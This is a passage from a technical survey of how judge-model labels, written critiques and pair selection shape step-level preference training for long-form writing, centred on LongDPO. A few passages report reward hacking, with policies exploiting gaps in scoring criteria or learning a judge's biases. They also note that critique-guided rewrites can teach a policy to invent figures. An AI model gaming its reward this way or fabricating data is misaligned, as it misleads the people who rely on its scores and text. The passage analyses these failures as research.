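Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in mathematics. They took 860,000 model-written solutions and labelled every step in two ways. For the Monte Carlo labels, a model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the solution and checked each step. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one on each of these two sets of labels and one on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

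| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 40.1 | **65.9** |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | **56.5** | 64.9 |

The two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. Monte Carlo labels record whether a solution can still reach the right final answer, which helps pick solutions that do. They are poor at locating mistakes, because a model can recover from a wrong step or get the right answer by luck. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2 percent, better than all three models.

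Monte Carlo labels also depend on the ability of the model that completes the solutions. Their F1 was 74.0 on easy school problems, against 60.9 for the judge labels, but only 19.8 against 36.1 on olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH dataset. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct, results got worse on both measures. A sound step on a hard problem often leads to failed completions, so a strict threshold would label it incorrect.

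They combined the two sources by keeping only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate placed the error at the same step, about 40 percent of the data. A model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels. Other groups have continued to work on Monte Carlo labels. *SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce their noise and the computation they require, and *StepWiser* (2025) uses them to train a judge that reasons about each step before scoring it.

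The two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. If three steps each have a 90 percent chance of being correct, and the chances are independent, the whole solution has a 73 percent chance. But if the three scores are forecasts of final success that rise from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 as the solution progresses, their product, about 0.50, isn't a useful estimate, because each forecast already takes the rest of the solution into account. The last one, 0.9, is the best estimate. Zhang and colleagues found this difference in practice. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum, while for models trained on judge or human labels, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

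These results partly support LongDPO's use of a judge. In mathematics, the aim was to find wrong steps, so information about what came after a step counted as noise. A reader of a family history cares about the finished text, so a label should partly reflect what comes after a step. But without an answer key, a Monte Carlo estimate for writing would contain all of the judge's biases plus the randomness of the completions. SuperWriter uses such estimates anyway and tries to reduce the noise by averaging over many texts.

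### In what sense the judge is stronger

A judge is usually a more capable model than the policy. LongDPO's judge has almost nine times as many parameters as its Llama-based policy, but it is not better at long-form writing. Ping and colleagues report scores for both models on LongBench-Write, a benchmark of writing tasks with a required length. Each model gets two scores out of 100, one for how closely its answers match the required length and one for quality, as graded by GPT-4o.

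| Model | Length | Quality | Length, tasks of 4,000 words or more | Quality, tasks of 4,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 59.0 | 80.3 | 0 | 78.0 |
| Policy before LongDPO (LongWriter-Llama, 8B) | 83.1 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

The gap in length arises because the policy's developers trained it specifically to write long texts. The gap in quality may be nearer two points than five, since Ping and colleagues also quote an earlier evaluation in which the policy scored 82.2. Either way, the judge can't be teaching the policy by example, so any advantage it has must lie in assessing text.

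Such an advantage is plausible, because a model can notice that a dead man has signed a contract by comparing two passages, whereas avoiding the mistake requires it to keep track of the death while composing everything else. But Ping and colleagues don't report a direct test of this judge's scores. They checked the reliability of GPT-4o, which grades the benchmark, and of three human annotators. Pairs of annotators agreed on 58 to 65 percent of comparisons between texts, with ties allowed, so their judgments wouldn't give even a perfect judge a clear standard to match.

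The nearest published evidence is again from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report ProcessBench results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later model of the same size and family. It found the first error in 72.5 percent of flawed solutions to school problems, but in only 28.2 percent of those to Omni-MATH problems, where it passed 90.5 percent of the sound solutions. It typically failed by accepting a flawed solution. If the judge behaves the same way with long texts, many contradictions will not lower a text's score. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had an average F1 of 87.9 on the same benchmark, compared with 58.0 for the Llama model. Liu and colleagues also find that a model's ability as a judge closely tracks its reasoning ability, at least in mathematics and coding. A developer who repeated LongDPO with a judge from 2026 could therefore expect better labels,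 though how much better they would be for writing is unknown.

Xie and colleagues gave an early warning in 2024 about judging without a reference. They had their 7-billion-parameter policy evaluate its own solutions, with and without an example answer in the prompt. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

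| Problems | AUC with example answer (%) | AUC without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 48.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 65.2 | 55.8 |

On competition problems, the model's judgment of its own work was useless without the example answer. LongDPO's judge is much larger and assesses another model's text, but it has no example answer either. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which also has a model judge its own steps to create preference pairs, notes that few researchers have studied models as judges of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. There is even less evidence about judging passages of an essay.

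### Biases that a policy can learn

Random errors in the labels mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a bias doesn't. Besides formatted text, judge models may favour answers in a certain position in the prompt, wordy answers and text from their own model family. LongDPO's judge scores one text at a time, so position can't affect its scores, but wordiness can. The prompt tells the judge to disregard the user's length requirements but doesn't tell it to ignore length, and the principle that rewards comprehensive information gives a fuller passage an obvious advantage.

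Newer models haven't solved these problems. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) compiled 3,712 pairs of answers to problems involving images. In 738 of the pairs, they inserted a flaw into one answer's reasoning but kept its correct conclusion. The equivalent in an essay would be a contradiction in the middle of a passage with a satisfying ending. Small open models were often insensitive to errors in the reasoning and were influenced by the length of an answer. Stronger commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT series, showed the same weaknesses.

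The experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that measuring success with the same kind of judge that made the labels can be misleading. They had Qwen3-8B models score 54,236 answers from a Mistral policy, kept the 1,871 with the clearest verdicts and trained the policy on them. The trained model had a win rate of 90.7 percent on a diagnostic with labels from the same judges. They treat this as a sign that the policy had learned the judges' criteria rather than as a measure of quality. A policy trained with SimPO on other data reached 87.6 percent on the same diagnostic but scored 7.23 on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, below the original model's 7.41.

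Independent judges also favoured Yao and colleagues' model, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the SimPO model's in 50.4 percent of comparisons and preferred the SimPO model's in 27.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 gave almost the same figures. Replacing the judges that selected the data changed which examples were kept but had little effect on the final results. The policy had thus learned to write answers that other judges also prefer, although GPT-4o and Claude may share some of Qwen's preferences.

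The danger grows as a method optimises harder for the score. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking in reinforcement learning that exploits gaps in a list of criteria. LongDPO optimises less hard because it collects its pairs before training, so the policy can't keep searching for passages that the judge overrates. The tree search still favours such passages, because it picks the highest-scoring of four candidates at each layer. The same judge also writes the critiques for weak winners, so its biases can influence the wording of a chosen step as well as the choice.

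## How written critiques change the data

A score ranks a passage but doesn't tell anyone how to improve it. A critique describes a strength or fault in words and often suggests a change. In work on preference data, critiques have four uses:

- They can justify a score. LongDPO's judge writes a brief analysis before it rates a step, but the search uses only the ratings.
- They can steer a search, when the verdict in a critique determines which branch the search extends next.
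- They can guide a rewrite, when a model reads the critique and produces a new version of the text.
- They can serve as training text, when a model learns to write critiques itself.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a 235-billion-parameter model's critiques of its answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Llama's accuracy when answering without a critique rose from 5.8 to 88.0 percent, compared with 37.3 percent after reinforcement learning alone. A critique can explain what went wrong even when nearly every attempt fails and a reward of zero carries little information.

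Apart from the analysis that precedes each rating, LongDPO uses critiques only to guide rewrites. The policy receives the suggestions as input when it generates training data, but the data doesn't contain them.

### From a weak winner to advice

The chosen step is only the best of four, and all four may be poor. Ping and colleagues examined 1,000 of their pairs and found many chosen steps with low scores. Sampling more siblings would sometimes produce a better one, but each can cost 2,048 tokens, and they cite earlier findings that the gains from a wider search are limited. They have the policy write the weak steps again:

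1. The software selects every chosen step with an average rating of 2.5 or less.
2. For each of the seven principles, it looks for a sibling with a higher rating on that principle.
3. If there is one, the judge receives the request, the principle and both passages, with the sibling first. It describes the sibling's strengths, explains why the sibling scores higher, and states its confidence from 1 to 5. It can also quote relevant text. Finally, it writes a suggestion of one or two sentences.
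4. The software sorts the critiques by confidence and takes the suggestions from the top three.
5. The policy receives the request, the partial response and the suggestions, and writes the step again.

The threshold is lower than it looks because a family history will normally get a 5 for being non-toxic and safe. The other six ratings must then average less than 2.1 for the step to qualify.

Suppose the second step of the family history, much shortened, reads: "After the crash of 1930, orders fell. The founder died in 1931 and his two sons took over. Orders fell again. It was a worrying time for everyone." One sibling gives sales figures, another opens with the reading of the will, and a third is dull but dates the Wall Street crash correctly. The judge rates them as follows:

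| Principle | Chosen step | Sales figures | Reading of the will | Correct date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| User's needs | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Format and logic | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Breadth | 1.5 | **2.5** | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reading experience | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.5** | 1.0 |
| Insight | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.0** | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.07 |

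The chosen step has the highest average, but a sibling beats it on four principles, so the judge writes four critiques. Their suggestions might be:

- Breadth, confidence 5: "Give figures for orders and staff to show the scale of the decline."
- Accuracy, confidence 4: "Date the crash to October 1929."
- Reading experience, confidence 3: "Open with a scene, such as the reading of the will."
- Insight, confidence 2: "Explain how the will affected later decisions."

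The policy gets the first three and writes this passage, which becomes the chosen step: "The lawyer read the will twice, because neither brother believed it the first time. Each of them now owned half the firm. Since the crash of October 1929, orders had fallen from 900 pumps a year to 340, and 60 of the 110 workers had gone."

In Ping and colleagues' formula, the policy's input includes the request, the earlier steps and the suggestions, but not the passage being rewritten. The policy therefore writes the passage afresh with advice, and anything good in the old version may be lost. In the example, the new passage no longer mentions the founder's death.

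The advice comes from comparisons with siblings, so it can't address a fault that all four passages share. If the chosen step is the best of the four on every principle, the judge writes no critique, and the step presumably stays as it is, however low its score.

The judge's instructions also presuppose that the first passage is better, since the judge is asked only to explain its higher score. The judge must give a reason even if random variation in the ratings put a sibling ahead by a tenth of a point. Weak reasons may rank lower because of their confidence scores, but there is no minimum, so a suggestion with a confidence of 1 goes to the policy if there are fewer than three others.

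The prompt has slots for the request, the principle and the two passages, but none for the earlier part of the answer. Unless the software adds that text to one of the slots, the judge can't check whether its suggestion fits the story so far. A sibling that failed the memory check could make this worse. If the search rejected a lively scene because the dead founder appears in it, the scene could still get a high rating for reading experience, and the judge might then recommend it as an example to follow.

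### Training without the advice

Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the partial response, $z$ the suggestions and $a'$ the rewritten step. The policy samples the step with the advice in view, but DPO changes its probability without the advice:

$$a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s, z), \qquad \text{training raises } \pi(a' \mid x, s)$$

After training, the policy is therefore more likely to write as if it had received the advice, which matters because users don't send a list of suggestions with every request. The method also makes good use of a judge that is worse than the policy at long-form writing, since the judge provides only an assessment and the policy writes the prose.

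Song and colleagues tested the same idea in reinforcement learning. Their model answered, read a critique and answered again. Training then made good second answers more likely as first answers. A judge model graded the results from 1 to 10 on LitBench, a story-writing benchmark. The model scored 4.20 before training and 8.80 after it, compared with 6.83 for reinforcement learning on single answers. Training on both attempts with the critique left in the prompt gave 6.41. On the more varied WritingBench, the gain was smaller, from 5.71 to 6.71.

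The rewritten step is not quite on-policy data, because the policy would rarely write it unprompted. The gap between the two situations is a product over tokens:

$$\frac{\pi(a' \mid x, s, z)}{\pi(a' \mid x, s)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a'_t \mid x, s, z, a'_{<t})}{\pi(a'_t \mid x, s, a'_{<t})}$$

If the advice makes each token 1 percent more probable, it makes a full step of 2,048 tokens about 700 million times more probable. Song and colleagues found that correcting for this ratio made training unstable, and they got better results without the correction. DPO doesn't correct for it either, so their result is mildly reassuring for LongDPO.

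What the policy learns depends on the kind of advice. It can apply "Open with a scene" to any family history. "Give figures" is riskier because the policy has no sales records, which is why it invented the 900 pumps. Invented figures do no harm in fiction, but in the history of a real firm they would be fabrications, and many such examples could teach the policy to add numbers whether or not it has the data. Suggestions that recur across thousands of steps will have the largest effect.

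Ping and colleagues are also not entirely clear about when the rewriting happens. In the text, they place it after the search has collected its pairs, but in the caption of their overview figure, they place it during the expansion of the tree. If it happens after the search, the policy has already written the third step as a continuation of the old second step. The third-layer pair then still has the weak passage in its partial response, and no later step builds on the rewrite.

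### When a rewrite makes things worse

Ping and colleagues say they train on the refined data, but they don't describe scoring the rewritten step or checking it against the memory pool. If there is no second check, every rewrite becomes a chosen step, even if it is worse than the original or the rejected sibling. When it is worse than the rejected sibling, DPO would push the policy toward the worse step.

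Experiments on revision suggest that this would happen fairly often. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models complete and correct feedback on requirements that software can check, such as an exact word count. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the weakest model to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Llama 3.1 8B, the basis of one of LongDPO's policies, reached 75.8 percent, and Qwen3 8B reached 38.1 percent. LongDPO's feedback is vaguer, and its policy gets only one attempt. But an imperfect rewrite is still useful if it is better than the passage it replaces.

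*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) covers more ordinary faults in answers. On naturally occurring cases, feedback raised the share of problems a small model fixed from 26 to 53 percent, and a larger model's share from 70 to 89 percent. The small model improved more, but with feedback it still failed in almost half the cases.

A second score would require the judge to read only one more passage for each rewrite. The software could then keep whichever version scored higher. Song and colleagues go further and use the second answer's score to decide whether training makes that answer more or less likely. They subtract the average score of the first answers from it. If that average is 0.5, a second answer that scores 0.8 gets a weight of +0.3, while one that scores 0.4 gets −0.1, so training makes it less likely.

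Re-scoring a rewrite with the same judge would be a lenient test. The policy has just followed that judge's suggestions, so the rewrite may score well because it matches the judge's preferences. A different judge would give a more independent check.

LongDPO's critiques improved the trained models compared with search alone, so the useful rewrites probably outweighed the harmful ones, though the number of each is unknown.

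### SPaR's search over rewrites

An earlier method checked every rewrite. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, wanted to train models to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a story that must end with a given sentence. They used two copies of one model, an actor that answers and a refiner that judges and corrects:

1. The actor writes several complete answers to an instruction.
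2. The refiner checks each answer requirement by requirement and decides whether it follows the instruction. It does this five times, and the majority decides.
3. An answer that fails becomes the root of a tree. The refiner writes several corrected versions and judges each of them.
4. If none passes, the refiner corrects the corrected versions, and so on until one passes or the search reaches its budget.
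5. DPO trains the actor on the failed answer as rejected and the successful correction as chosen.
6. The refiner trains on its own judgements and successful corrections.

The judgements steer the search, guide the rewrites and serve as training text. Each node here is a complete answer, unlike the nodes in LongDPO's tree, and a branch leads to another version of that answer instead of a continuation.

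SPaR's refiner is given the text it corrects and changes as little of it as possible. Cheng and colleagues argue that independently sampled answers differ in too many irrelevant ways. If one story retells Little Red Riding Hood and the other Hansel and Gretel, the required last sentence is only one of hundreds of differences. They tested this by training a model on pairs in which the rejected story lacked a required first or last sentence. The model improved when the chosen text was the same story with the sentence added, but ended up worse than before training when it was a different story with the right sentences.

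In LongDPO, the policy writes each revised step from scratch, and the step is paired with a sibling from the search tree, so the two passages differ in many details at once. Pairing the new passage with a lightly edited version of itself would isolate one improvement, but many faults in long-form writing, such as a dull chapter, can't be fixed by changing one sentence.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found a similar benefit in mathematics from staying close to the original. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict, without help, the tokens it would predict with help in its prompt. The help was either a reference solution or a critique in which a 32-billion-parameter model copied the correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones. The trained model answered 35.8 percent of the test problems correctly with critique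 training and 30.6 percent with reference-solution training. Training with reference solutions also penalised correct steps for being worded differently from the reference. The test had only 30 problems, and they picked the best checkpoint on those same problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues compared ways of finding a successful correction on 200 failed answers. All methods except the single attempt had the same computing budget. Both GPT-4o and the trained refiner then judged the results:

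| Method | Success according to GPT-4o (%) | Success according to the refiner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Best of several attempts | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Repeated correction of one answer | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| Tree search, breadth first | 79.0 | 90.5 |

Both judges rated the search best but gave it different scores. GPT-4o rated the refiner's corrections and GPT-4o mini's equally, at 79.0 percent. The refiner rated its own corrections at 90.5 percent and GPT-4o mini's at 71.0 percent. When the refiner judged corrections by its versions from the first two of three training rounds, its ratings stayed within 1.5 points of GPT-4o's. A model that checks its own corrections can therefore overstate their success, even when it judges similar models' work much as an outside judge does.

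### The policy's own critiques and the judge's

LongDPO needs a 70-billion-parameter judge for its scores, but the policy could write the critiques itself. Ping and colleagues compared the two options at three thresholds and changed nothing else. They measured the trained policies on LongBench-Write:

| Policy | Threshold | Length, own critiques | Length, judge's critiques | Quality, own critiques | Quality, judge's critiques |
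|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 2.0 | 84.01 | 86.69 | 86.72 | 89.57 |
| Llama, 8B | 2.5 | 86.45 | 87.38 | 87.60 | 88.19 |
| Llama, 8B | 3.0 | 85.04 | 86.47 | 86.54 | 86.80 |
| Qwen, 7B | 2.0 | 81.10 | 83.06 | 86.17 | 88.26 |
| Qwen, 7B | 2.5 | 82.93 | 83.54 | 87.52 | 88.54 |
| Qwen, 7B | 3.0 | 81.16 | 82.47 | 87.89 | 88.51 |

Three of these averages don't match the scores for the four length groups they summarize. Recalculating them from the groups gives 88.28 for Llama's quality at 2.5, 87.36 for its length at 3.0 and 88.41 for Qwen's quality at 3.0, all with the judge's critiques. The corrections don't change the ranking of the critics.

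The judge's critiques gave better results in all twelve comparisons, but at the threshold of 2.5 that LongDPO uses, the advantage is at most about one point. When GPT-4o graded the LongDPO models' answers three times, the quality scores varied by about half a point, and each row appears to come from a single training run. The agreement across all twelve comparisons is therefore better evidence for the judge's critiques than any one of these gaps.

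On tasks of 4,000 words or more, the Qwen policy gained much more from the judge's critiques than from its own. At a threshold of 2.5, its quality was 85.4 with the judge's critiques and 79.2 with its own, and the judge's critiques also led by more than four points at 2.0 and 3.0. For the Llama policy, the judge's critiques led by 2.7 points at 2.5 but trailed slightly at 2.0 and 3.0. So only the Qwen results give good support to the claim that long answers need an outside critic.

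The policy's task in this experiment was easier than self-critique usually is, because the judge's ratings had already established which passage was better on which principle and the policy only had to explain why. This may be why its critiques did nearly as well. The experiment doesn't show that a policy could run the whole procedure without a stronger judge.

Raising the threshold led to more rewriting but didn't reliably improve quality. With the judge's critiques, Llama's quality fell from 89.57 at a threshold of 2.0 to 86.80 at 3.0, while Qwen's hardly changed. This is possibly because a higher threshold also selects passages that are already acceptable. These have less to gain from a rewrite, and because rewrites aren't scored again, worse ones aren't filtered out. On the longest tasks, both policies had their best quality at a threshold of 2.5. But Ping and colleagues don't mention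 using a separate set of tasks to choose that threshold, so their main results may benefit slightly from the choice.

### When self-critique works

A model that criticises its own text may miss the errors it made while writing. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models. If the policy has learned that the crash happened in 1930, it will not flag that date as a mistake. LongDPO's comparison with siblings helps a little, because one of the four samples may contain the right date.

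Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models that revised their answers with no outside help. Revision helped most on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check, where it removed about two thirds of the errors and changed at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and its score fell, which didn't happen with the other models.

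Stav and colleagues didn't test long-form writing, which has more in common with Codenames than with logic problems. A model can check whether a date agrees with an earlier chapter, but it can't check in the same way whether an opening is dull. If the pattern they found carries over, self-critique should be most useful for finding contradictions and missed requirements, and least useful for style.

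Feedback from a stronger critic helps more, even when the weaker critic also has the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at problems with known solutions. After each failure, the model was told only that it was wrong, or received feedback written either by itself or by GPT-4.1 mini, both with access to the solution. Results generally improved in that order. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 percent accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong.

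Every model still fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to act on good feedback, not because the feedback was bad. A better judge would therefore improve LongDPO's suggestions, but the policy would still have to use them to write a better passage, and only scoring the new passage would show whether it had.

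## Turning the tree into training pairs and a loss

One pass down LongDPO's tree produces up to 16 scored steps for each request, but DPO trains on pairs. Four sibling steps can form six pairs, and the rule for choosing among them affects what the policy learns.

### Which siblings to compare

In each layer, LongDPO pairs the highest-scoring step that passes the memory check with another step drawn at random. Suppose four candidates for the second step of the family history score 3.6, 3.4, 3.3 and 2.2, and the one with 3.6 contradicts the founder's death. LongDPO then chooses the 3.4. Pairing it with the 2.2 shows a clear difference in quality, but the draw may instead pick the 3.3, which scores almost the same. It may also pick the 3.6, because Ping and colleagues don't exclude inconsistent steps from the draw. That pair would train the model to prefer the consistent step even though the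 judge scored it lower. The loss gives all three possible pairs the same weight.

At each depth of the tree, Xie and colleagues choose one group of siblings and pair the step with the highest value $Q$ with the step with the lowest. To choose the group, they multiply each parent's visit count by the range of visit counts among its children and take the parent with the highest product. The pair therefore comes from a well-explored part of the tree where the search visited some steps much more often than others.

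Their labels still contain errors. On mathematics problems, 81.2 percent of the training signals were accurate when the search had no worked solutions to draw on, compared with 97.9 percent when it had them. To allow for wrong labels, they soften each one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(1-\epsilon)\ln\sigma(m) + \epsilon\ln\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1} = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

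Here $m$ is the DPO margin, and $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the chosen and rejected steps. If the search visited the chosen step four times and the rejected one once, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the loss treats the label as 80 percent likely to be right. At the start of training, the gradient from this pair is 60 percent as large as it would be without smoothing. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.39, where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8, whereas without smoothing a larger margin always lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes margins above 1.39 back down.

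With three visits against two, the best margin is only 0.41. With equal visits it is zero, so the softened loss favours neither step, and if the rejected step has more visits, the loss favours that step. LongDPO couldn't use this formula if its search makes a single pass, because the visit counts would be a poor measure of quality. It could use the difference between two judge scores instead.

Another option is to discard close pairs. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, trained reasoning models that alternate between a short plan for the next step and the step itself. They estimate the chance $g$ of a correct final answer after each candidate, using eight completions, and keep a pair only if

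$$\ln g(s a_w) - \ln g(s a_l) > 0.4$$

where $s$ is the partial response and $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the chosen and rejected steps. The chosen step must make success about 1.5 times as likely. If the estimate is simply the share of correct completions, eight successes against six fail this test, while two against one pass it. On hard problems, then, a single lucky completion can be enough to create a pair. LongDPO has no minimum gap, although a threshold of 0.2 points on the judge's scale would remove near-ties like the 3.4 and the 3.3.

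### Best against random and best against worst

Pukdee and colleagues worked out what reward a Bradley-Terry model learns when the chosen text is the best of $N$ samples. Let $F$ be a text's quantile, the share of the policy's samples that score no higher. To get exact formulas, they assumed at first that the rejected text comes from a separate draw, either one random sample or the worst of $N$ new samples. If no single text has a large probability, their results simplify to

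$$r_{\text{random}} = (N-1)\ln F + \text{constant}, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = (N-1)\ln\frac{F}{1-F} + \text{constant}$$

Both rewards rise with $F$, so both rules teach the correct order, but they place texts at different distances from each other. With $N = 4$, the differences in learned reward are:

| Texts compared | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 95th and 80th percentile | 0.52 | 4.67 |
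| 80th and 50th | 1.41 | 4.16 |
| 50th and 20th | 2.75 | 4.16 |
| 20th and 5th | 4.16 | 4.67 |

A difference of 0.52 gives the better text a 63 percent chance of winning, and a difference of 4.67 gives it a 99 percent chance. Best-against-random data therefore separates poor texts from mediocre ones much more sharply than good texts from excellent ones. In this data, good texts are often rejected because they lost to something slightly better, whereas poor texts are rarely chosen. Best-against-worst data separates texts about equally well at both ends of the range.

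In practice both texts come from the same $N$ samples. The better text is then always preferred, however small the difference, and no exact formula exists. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned rewards approach the formulas as $N$ grows, and that they do so faster with best-against-worst pairs. Four is a small $N$, so the table is only a rough guide. In their experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, best-against-worst produced more accurate reward models when there were few pairs, and the two rules did about equally well when there were many.

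The same mathematics works for partial texts, with the request and the partial response together as the input and the four siblings as the samples. By this reasoning, LongDPO's pairs mainly teach the policy to avoid poor steps, and less to distinguish good steps from excellent ones. Rejecting the lowest-scoring sibling instead would require no extra scoring, since the judge has already scored all four.

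The theory also assumes that labels are always right. A judge makes mistakes, probably most often on close pairs, and drawing the rejected step at random produces more close pairs, which is another reason to reject the worst step. But the theory requires the chosen step to be the best of four samples, and LongDPO's is not always the best because of the memory check and the rewritten steps. Pukdee and colleagues also left open how the choice of pairs affects a trained policy.

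### Score gaps and irrelevant differences

The best and worst of four passages may also differ in irrelevant ways, and Cheng and colleagues found with SPaR that such differences can spoil a pair. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

$\Delta r$ is the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model. $\Delta e$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $\Delta p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores well if $\Delta r$ is large while $\Delta e$ and $\Delta p$ are small.

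Huang and Goyal trained small chat models on several datasets built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. They then used DCRM to pick one pair from five responses, instead of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as usual. The win rate rose from 22.8 to 24.8 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but hardly changed for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

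Selecting responses by similarity alone, without the reward gap, lowered the Llama 2 model's win rate from 22.4 percent with the full formula to 14.8 percent. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate on AlpacaEval to 24.0 percent but lowered it on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 16.1 to 14.6 percent. The evidence for using the reward gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using a short edit distance.

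The partial response shared by a step-level pair adds nothing to either distance. Two versions of an 8,192-token answer that split at the fourth layer can differ only in their last 2,048 tokens, while two separately sampled answers can differ throughout. But the reward gap may also shrink, and DCRM rises only if the gap shrinks by less than the distance. Ping and colleagues report neither quantity for their pairs. Huang and Goyal's responses typically differed by a few hundred tokens, so their results may not apply to passages of 1,500 words.

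More elaborate selection doesn't always improve results. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with pairs from an active selection method, which chooses requests where the policy is uncertain, then responses that differ widely in the policy's implicit reward. A judge labelled both sets of pairs. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model. They tested only one selection method, on complete responses, but their result is a reason to compare any new rule for choosing step-level pairs with random selection.

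### The step-level loss and the shared prefix

Once it has a pair, LongDPO applies the DPO loss to the two steps and treats everything before them as input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(xs, a_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(xs, a_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(xs,a) = \ln\pi_\theta(a \mid x,s) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,s)$$

Here $xs$ is the request followed by the partial response. A developer could also run ordinary DPO with the request alone as input and the partial response plus either the chosen step ($sa_w$) or the rejected step ($sa_l$) as the two responses. The shared partial response cancels in the loss, so this doesn't train on it.

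The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so it splits at the point where the step begins:

$$\ln\pi(sa \mid x) = \ln\pi(s \mid x) + \ln\pi(a \mid x,s)$$

This holds for both the policy and the reference model. Subtracting one from the other splits the log-ratio in the same way:

$$h_\theta(x, sa) = h_\theta(x, s) + h_\theta(xs, a)$$

The DPO margin depends on the difference between the two log-ratios:

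$$h_\theta(x, sa_w) - h_\theta(x, sa_l) = \big[h_\theta(x,s) + h_\theta(xs,a_w)\big] - \big[h_\theta(x,s) + h_\theta(xs,a_l)\big]$$

The term for the prefix appears once with each sign, which leaves

$$h_\theta(x, sa_w) - h_\theta(x, sa_l) = h_\theta(xs,a_w) - h_\theta(xs,a_l)$$

Suppose the log-ratio is +5 for the prefix, +2 for the chosen step and −1 for the rejected one. The prefix plus each step then has a log-ratio of +7 or +4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between these longer texts is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the margin between the steps alone is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The prefix adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so the two margins are equal for every setting of the parameters, and so are the losses and the updates. The step-level loss is therefore ordinary DPO on pairs of texts that share a prefix.

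The prefix cancels only if it consists of the same tokens in both texts. In SimPO, it also fails to cancel when the two steps differ in length, because SimPO divides by length and so gives the prefix a different weight in each text. If the software adds an end-of-answer marker after each step, as it normally would after a complete response, training also changes how likely the policy is to stop there.

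### What the loss ablation compares

Ping and colleagues tested the step-level loss against ordinary DPO on LongGenBench. This benchmark asks for long texts with many required parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week. The completion rate measures how many of the parts the model delivers:

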